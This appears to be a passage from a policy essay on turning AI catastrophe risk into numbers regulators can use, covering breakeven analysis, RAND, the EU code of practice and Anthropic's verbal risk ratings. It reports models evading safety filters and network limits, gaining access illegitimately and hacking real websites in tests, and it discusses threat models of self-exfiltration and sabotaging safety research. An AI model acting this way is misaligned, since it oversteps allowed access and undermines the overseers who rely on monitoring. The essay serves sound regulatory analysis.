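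| Safety testing | $2 billion | 10% | 5% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4 million |
| Limits on releases | $10 billion | 20% | 2% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1.6 million |

Incident reporting gives the most protection for the money, whatever the baseline risk and however many people the catastrophe would kill. An agency with a limited budget could start there without asking anyone for a probability of catastrophe, but it would need one to decide how many measures to fund. If a million people would die and the baseline risk is one in 1,000 a year, only incident reporting is worth its cost. At one in 100, all three measures are, provided their effects don't overlap. The breakeven baselines in the last column are so low that most forecasters would approve all three.

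The order depends entirely on the shares, for which the evidence is weakest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, meaning the chance that catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Halving the hazard would lower that to about 6 percent, but no experiment has shown that a research program of any size would halve it.

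Modelers who lack an estimate of catastrophe risk borrow other people's opinions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether AI companies should take computing power for safety work from their customers or from other research. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and assumes that a 12-month pause lowers this to 40 percent. Those two numbers determine how productive safety research is in the model. They imply that the pause cuts total hazard from about 1.39 to 0.51, so the 63 percent reduction is itself an assumption.

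The paper's comparisons between policies vary less than its estimates of the risk, which supports using such models to rank measures, but the comparisons are still far from exact. Doing customer-funded safety work early, rather than spreading it evenly, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.53 to 8.54 percentage points. An agency could conclude that early work is probably better, but the top of that range is 16 times the bottom.

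Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, say it is uncertain how effective legal and policy measures are against such harms. To find the most promising measures, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's answers. The participants were 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. A Delphi study is a reasonable way to choose which measures to test first, but the answers are still opinions about what would work.

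Tests of particular safeguards could help estimate the share of the risk that some rules would remove. Suppose the $2 billion rule requires AI companies to block requests for help with making a virus, and the epidemic it is meant to prevent would cause a $1 trillion loss. To break even, the rule has to lower the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the safeguard stops only 40 percent of hired testers' attempts to get past it, the risk from AI-assisted attacks must be at least 0.5 percent a year for the rule to break even. If it stops 80 percent, a risk of 0.25 percent a year is enough.

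Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 put the baseline risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. A safeguard that stops 80 percent of attempts would easily pass the breakeven test at the higher figure. At the lower figure, it would pass only if AI were involved in most of the risk. That is doubtful, because the figure includes laboratory accidents and attacks that don't use AI. Testers working on one company's model also can't measure how many attackers would switch to a model without the safeguard, much as TSA's scanners could not stop a bomber who boarded in Amsterdam.

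## Official assessments and company reports that put AI risk in words

A breakeven threshold shows an official how much risk a rule must remove, but she still has to find out how large the risk is. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and to estimate the likelihood of each where this was "reasonably feasible and credible". The department assigned the work to a research center that RAND runs for it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave frequencies for asteroids and volcanoes but declined to give a probability for AI.

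### RAND's assessment for Congress

| Hazard | Likelihood in RAND's summary |
|---|---|
| Asteroid that destroys a city | About once in 100 years |
| Asteroid that devastates a country | About once in 100,000 years |
| Asteroid that devastates the world | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to more than 80% |
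| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

An agency could use the asteroid figures directly in a cost-benefit analysis. If an impact of the largest kind killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be $8 billion a year. A $2 billion-a-year program to detect and deflect asteroids would break even if it removed a quarter of the risk.

Even a good probability estimate is of little use if nobody can act on it. RAND gives a probability for supervolcanoes but knows of no credible way to prevent an eruption, so an agency has no preventive rule to evaluate. For AI, RAND lists several possible measures, including a pause in development, but gives no probability that an agency could use to evaluate them.

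Willis and colleagues used "deeply uncertain" to mean that analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the important factors are related, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. They had little evidence about AI and doubted that a formal survey of experts would make up for the lack. For the foreseeable future, they expected to have low confidence in any probability, whatever its source.

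They also thought that comparing six different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. They described, step by step, how each disaster could unfold and what might interrupt it. This can show an official which steps researchers understand and where she could intervene. But an agency considering a single AI rule doesn't need to compare AI with volcanoes, so this second reason matters less to it than the lack of evidence.

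Willis and colleagues do cite other people's probabilities. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2019 and 2022, the median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5, 2 and 5 percent. In another study, 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. Willis and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of what the AI community believes and as a reason for more research.

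They gave no probability of their own, but they still judged the risk. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity in the next 30 years, and called the likelihood over a longer period, such as a century, unknowable. They thought AI was about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". One of their tables lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but they write in the accompanying text that uncertainty makes the change hard to determine with any confidence.

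An official could quote this chapter selectively as easily as a survey. "No compelling evidence" sounds like "unlikely", although Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence in an outcome does not mean that it is improbable. Their use of "epistemic uncertainty" for things nobody can know could also confuse readers, because statisticians usually use the term for things that more research could reveal.

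Willis and colleagues suggest ways to respond to and recover from the other five hazards, such as stockpiling food or evacuating people, but they write that such measures are "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. This left FEMA, which exists to respond to disasters, with no response measures to prepare for AI. Yet the same chapter describes how an attack on AI systems in a power grid could cut power to hospitals, and FEMA could plan for that without knowing its probability.

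### What the European Union asks companies for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet them. CSET, the Georgetown research center where Lohn works, thinks the code's safety and security chapter may shape what governments elsewhere expect.

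A company that follows the code must estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic, or society-wide, risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a company could write "0.01 percent a year", "2 out of 5" or "low". AI Frontiers considers the requirement a major advance on what companies did before, partly because they must also describe how a model could cause harm.

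According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, companies develop acceptance criteria, the standards for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. Before releasing a model, they send a report on it to the Commission's AI Office.

Describing risk in words causes fewer problems here than in an American regulatory impact assessment, because the AI Office has to understand why the company thinks the risk is acceptable, not show that the benefits of a release exceed its costs. But if one company accepts any risk up to "low" and another accepts any risk up to "2 out of 5", the office can't tell which has the stricter standard. It could ask both to estimate the probability of the same event over the same period. Even if it didn't trust the estimates, it could use a large difference between them to decide where to ask questions.

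### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic regularly rates, in words, the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe. It published a trial assessment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), and has since rated new models in its system cards, the documents that accompany a release.

| Date | Assessment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
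| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk Report on all current models | Low |

"Very low" evidently covers a range of risks, since the risk rose at least once and was still rated "very low". In its April report, Anthropic warned that it would have to speed up work on safeguards to keep risks low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 compares that model only with earlier Sonnets. A reader can tell the direction of each change, but not whether the risk grew by 10% or tenfold.

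Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 supports the rating with experience from earlier models, the incentives that training creates and tests of the model's behavior. It also argues that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. The argument from unreliability gets weaker as models become more capable, even if their intentions are no worse.

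In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying tendencies. It monitored the model's use inside the company and found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and a few to gain access to a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

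That percentage is more informative than "very low", although it measures something much less serious than a catastrophe. It would mean up to 100 such attempts in a million responses. A regulator could ask how many responses the company monitors, how many attempts succeeded and whether the rate is rising.

Anthropic published its August Risk Report three weeks after the Opus 5 card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz describes these incidents in *Anthropic Risk Report*. During testing, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

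Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. This is an observed frequency, which nobody has for an AI catastrophe, but it applies only to these tests, and many of the runs were probably similar to one another. Anthropic's failure to notice the incidents was more worrying for the rating, because its case for low risk depends partly on noticing when a model misbehaves.

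The change of word doesn't show that the models became more dangerous in three weeks. The August report covers the period up to July 15, before Anthropic released the Opus 5 card on July 24. Some of the change came from what Anthropic had learned about its own monitoring. The August report also covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

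According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic changed its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that one of its automated filters had a gap for eleven months. An official who relied on the earlier assessment would have been relying on a partly missing safeguard. A numerical estimate based on the same filter would also have been wrong, but the official could have asked how much the number changed when Anthropic found the gap.

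### The calculation behind the word

The August rating rests on an argument that resembles a formula. As Mowshowitz restates it, Anthropic divides the risk into three parts and treats each as the product of a probability, the expected harm and the share of that harm which safeguards would fail to prevent:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
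| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

Verbal probabilities are hard to multiply. Suppose that "very unlikely" in the middle row means 8 percent a year, as people typically read it, that safeguards fail 40 percent of the time, and that one failure in ten kills a million people. The yearly risk of such a catastrophe is then 8% × 40% × 10%, or 0.32 percent. The hypothetical $2 billion rule, which removes a tenth of that risk, would produce a net gain of $1.2 billion a year.

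If "very unlikely" means one in 1,000, the yearly risk is 0.004 percent and the rule produces a net loss of almost $2 billion. Anthropic surely means much less than 8 percent, but an official who reads only the words can't tell whether the company means one in 100 or one in 100,000.

Mowshowitz doubts the middle row for another reason. If a model were misaligned in many situations and Anthropic didn't know, the company would have missed the problem in all its tests, so its safeguards probably wouldn't work as intended either. If safeguards then failed 90 percent of the time instead of 40, the risk would more than double. Anthropic accepts the related point that if its models turned out to be good at concealing what they do, several of its other claims would fail as well. These are common-cause failures, which were also a problem in the reactor study, and an analyst can miss them as easily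 when describing risk in words as when estimating it in numbers.

The formula also leaves out some risks. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or sabotaging safety research. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the company also rates the risk from all other pathways as low, but calls the company's arguments for this unsatisfying. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the main threats exclude cyberattacks.

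According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks its claims by themselves imply a very low risk, but chose the word "low" instead because it had become less certain. The word therefore combines the size of the risk with the company's confidence in its estimate. An official might want to treat the two differently, since a poorly understood risk also calls for research. A company could separate them by giving a range, or by using one word for the risk and another for its confidence.

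### What a regulator can do with the rating

Even if an agency knew what number Anthropic meant by "low", it couldn't use that number as the baseline for the $2 billion rule. The rating covers one company's current models, but the baseline would have to cover every developer whose models the rule affected, for as long as it was in force. A risk that is low for each of ten companies may not be low for the ten together, and Anthropic's report doesn't rate future models.

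Comparisons over time are also difficult because definitions change. Anthropic states in its system cards whether a model crosses a threshold for helping people develop new biological or chemical weapons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic made this threshold harder to reach while describing the change as a clarification. If so, a model reported as below the threshold in a recent card might have crossed the old one.

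Still, the August report was more useful to a regulator than a bare probability would have been. It runs to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of such reports, was impressed by how much Anthropic voluntarily disclosed. A regulator who reads about the internet access and the gap in the filter can ask other companies whether they have looked for the same mistakes, which she would have had no reason to do if Anthropic had published only "0.01 percent."

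Outside review would make either kind of estimate more credible. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reviewed the 2025 pilot. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can ask for an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz says it hasn't done so. A reviewer could at least check whether the company would have changed the word after a bad result, which is hard for readers to verify when the word has no stated boundary.

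### Proposals for numerical limits

Some people want companies to calculate the probability that Anthropic describes in words. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged developers to work out the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI before they build it. He and his colleagues call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, where scientists calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

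The comparison is more useful as a standard of seriousness than as a method. The physicists had measurements of how atomic nuclei react and an established theory to connect them. AI developers could multiply the probabilities of several steps toward losing control, but they would have to guess most of those probabilities. Asking for the calculation might still help, because a company would have to write down each guess, and outsiders could see which ones determined the result.

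In a 2024 paper, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend a more limited role for numbers. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself (for example, by setting a maximum increase in the probability of a certain attack), from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. They think risk thresholds are better justified in principle, but that risk is too hard to measure reliably. They would therefore use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capabilities, which testers can observe.

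For example, a government might decide that AI must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by more than one in 10,000. Experts would estimate what level of capability would raise the chance by that much, and companies would test for that level. The estimate could easily be wrong, as the forecasts about novices in the laboratory were. But officials could revise the capability threshold as evidence came in, without debating again how much risk the public should bear.

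Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, are concerned about who conducts that argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks, and the public and its representatives should decide how much risk to accept.

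Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to a yearly risk of death no higher than about one in 10,000, which he compared with the ordinary risks people accept, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals its yearly probability. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put that probability at about one in 20,000 for AI, half of Starr's upper limit, and the AI experts put it at about one in 2,500, four times the limit. Both figures are thousands of times higher than his design target.

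A limit on individual risk can be too lenient for disasters that kill many people at once. If an AI catastrophe killed a million of the 340 million people in the United States, its probability could be as high as 3.4 percent a year before the average person's annual risk reached one in 10,000. The expected loss would be $340 billion a year. Starr distinguished individual risk from societal risk, which is the probability of an event with many deaths. A limit for AI would need to cover both.

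Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over the public's decision. They say these groups use fears of extinction and of losing an arms race with China to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail established safety standards. The charge fits companies that sell to the military better than it fits researchers who warn of catastrophe and want development to slow down. They also make the nuclear precedent sound more democratic than it was, since the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors.

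A weakness of verbal ratings is that when a company calls a risk "low", it also suggests that the risk is acceptable, whereas "one in 10,000 a year" does not. A researcher who wants elected officials to decide how much risk to accept therefore has a reason to give them a number, or at least to avoid words that imply a judgment about whether the risk is acceptable.

### Scenarios that underwriters could price

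Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest a way to turn descriptions into probabilities. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who estimate losses for a living, would then attach a probability and a cost to each. The process would repeat, and officials would receive a summary of the results.

The underlying model comes from insurance. If *N* events happen in a period and event *i* causes a loss of *Z*ᵢ, the total loss is the sum of the *Z*ᵢ. When the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often events occur, the expected total is the expected number of events times the average loss. A scenario that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. If the team thinks of another that happens once in 200 years and costs $1 trillion, the total rises by $5 billion, to $7 billion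 a year. An analyst who never imagined the second scenario would miss most of the risk, which is why Carpenter and colleagues put so much effort into imagining scenarios.

They also want the two teams to be independent. This seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks describing a disaster vividly may start to think it is likely. They expect the underwriters to lower some fears and raise others.

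The main precedent for using underwriters covers only part of the task. US insurers already have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The government gives them the location, the wind and the amount of explosive, but doesn't ask how likely the attack is. Underwriters might therefore do well at the part of an AI estimate that depends on buildings and workers, but no better than anyone else at the probability.

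### Farber's four-part statement

The legal scholar Daniel Farber has proposed the most careful way to do without a probability. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, he offers new language for the White House guidance on regulatory analysis. When an agency can't quantify the likelihood of an outcome with confidence, it would have to supply four things. Here is how an agency might fill them in for the $2 billion rule:

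| What Farber requires | What an AI agency might write |
|---|---|
| A statement that it can't quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence | We have no reliable estimate of the yearly chance that an AI system kills a million people. |
| Why the outcome matters to the rule | The rule breaks even if it lowers that chance by one in 5,000. Our other figures don't include this benefit. |
| A summary of the credible scientific evidence | Models have broken into real websites during tests. In a trial, AI did not measurably help novices complete laboratory tasks. |
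| The agency's evaluation, using generally accepted methods | We describe three ways a catastrophe could happen, and the point at which the rule would interrupt each. |

An agency that followed this format could not list the $2 billion cost and leave the benefit blank. It would have to say that a benefit was missing, why it mattered and what evidence supported it. The format would also have helped with the EPA analyses that mentioned important missing benefits without calculating how large they had to be. Farber adapted the wording from federal guidelines on environmental impact statements, so agencies and courts would know how to apply it.

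His proposal covers even low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis has credible scientific support and is not "pure conjecture". Opponents of an AI rule would probably focus on that condition. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described scenarios in which a highly capable AI causes a global catastrophe as thought exercises without empirical support. The break-ins of 2026 give an agency better evidence that AI systems can do unauthorized harm, but they don't show that such harm could grow into a catastrophe. The requirement to use generally accepted methods is also hard to meet, since researchers have not agreed on any for this subject.

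Farber mentions several techniques that agencies could use to compare scenarios without assigning probabilities. One, called α-maxmin, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with a weight of α on the worst. Suppose the agency believes only that the baseline risk is somewhere between 0.01 and 5 percent a year. The expected yearly losses, including the cost of the rule, are:

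| Option | Best case (0.01%) | Worst case (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1 billion | $500 billion |
| The $2 billion rule | $2.9 billion | $452 billion |

The rule saves $48 billion in the worst case and wastes $1.9 billion in the best. It therefore has the better score if

α × 48 > (1 − α) × 1.9

which is true when α is greater than about 0.04. An official who gives the worst case even a twentieth of the weight should adopt the rule.

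She would make the same choice if she thought there was a 5 percent chance that the higher baseline was correct, so α functions much like a probability. But α expresses how cautious she wants to be, and a researcher has no special authority to decide that. Farber would have agencies look to the statute for guidance, for instance where Congress has asked for an adequate margin of safety. The researcher would supply the two ends of the range, and the result depends heavily on the upper one. If the upper end were 0.2 percent instead of 5 percent, the rule would only break even in the worst case, and no value of α below 1 could justify it.
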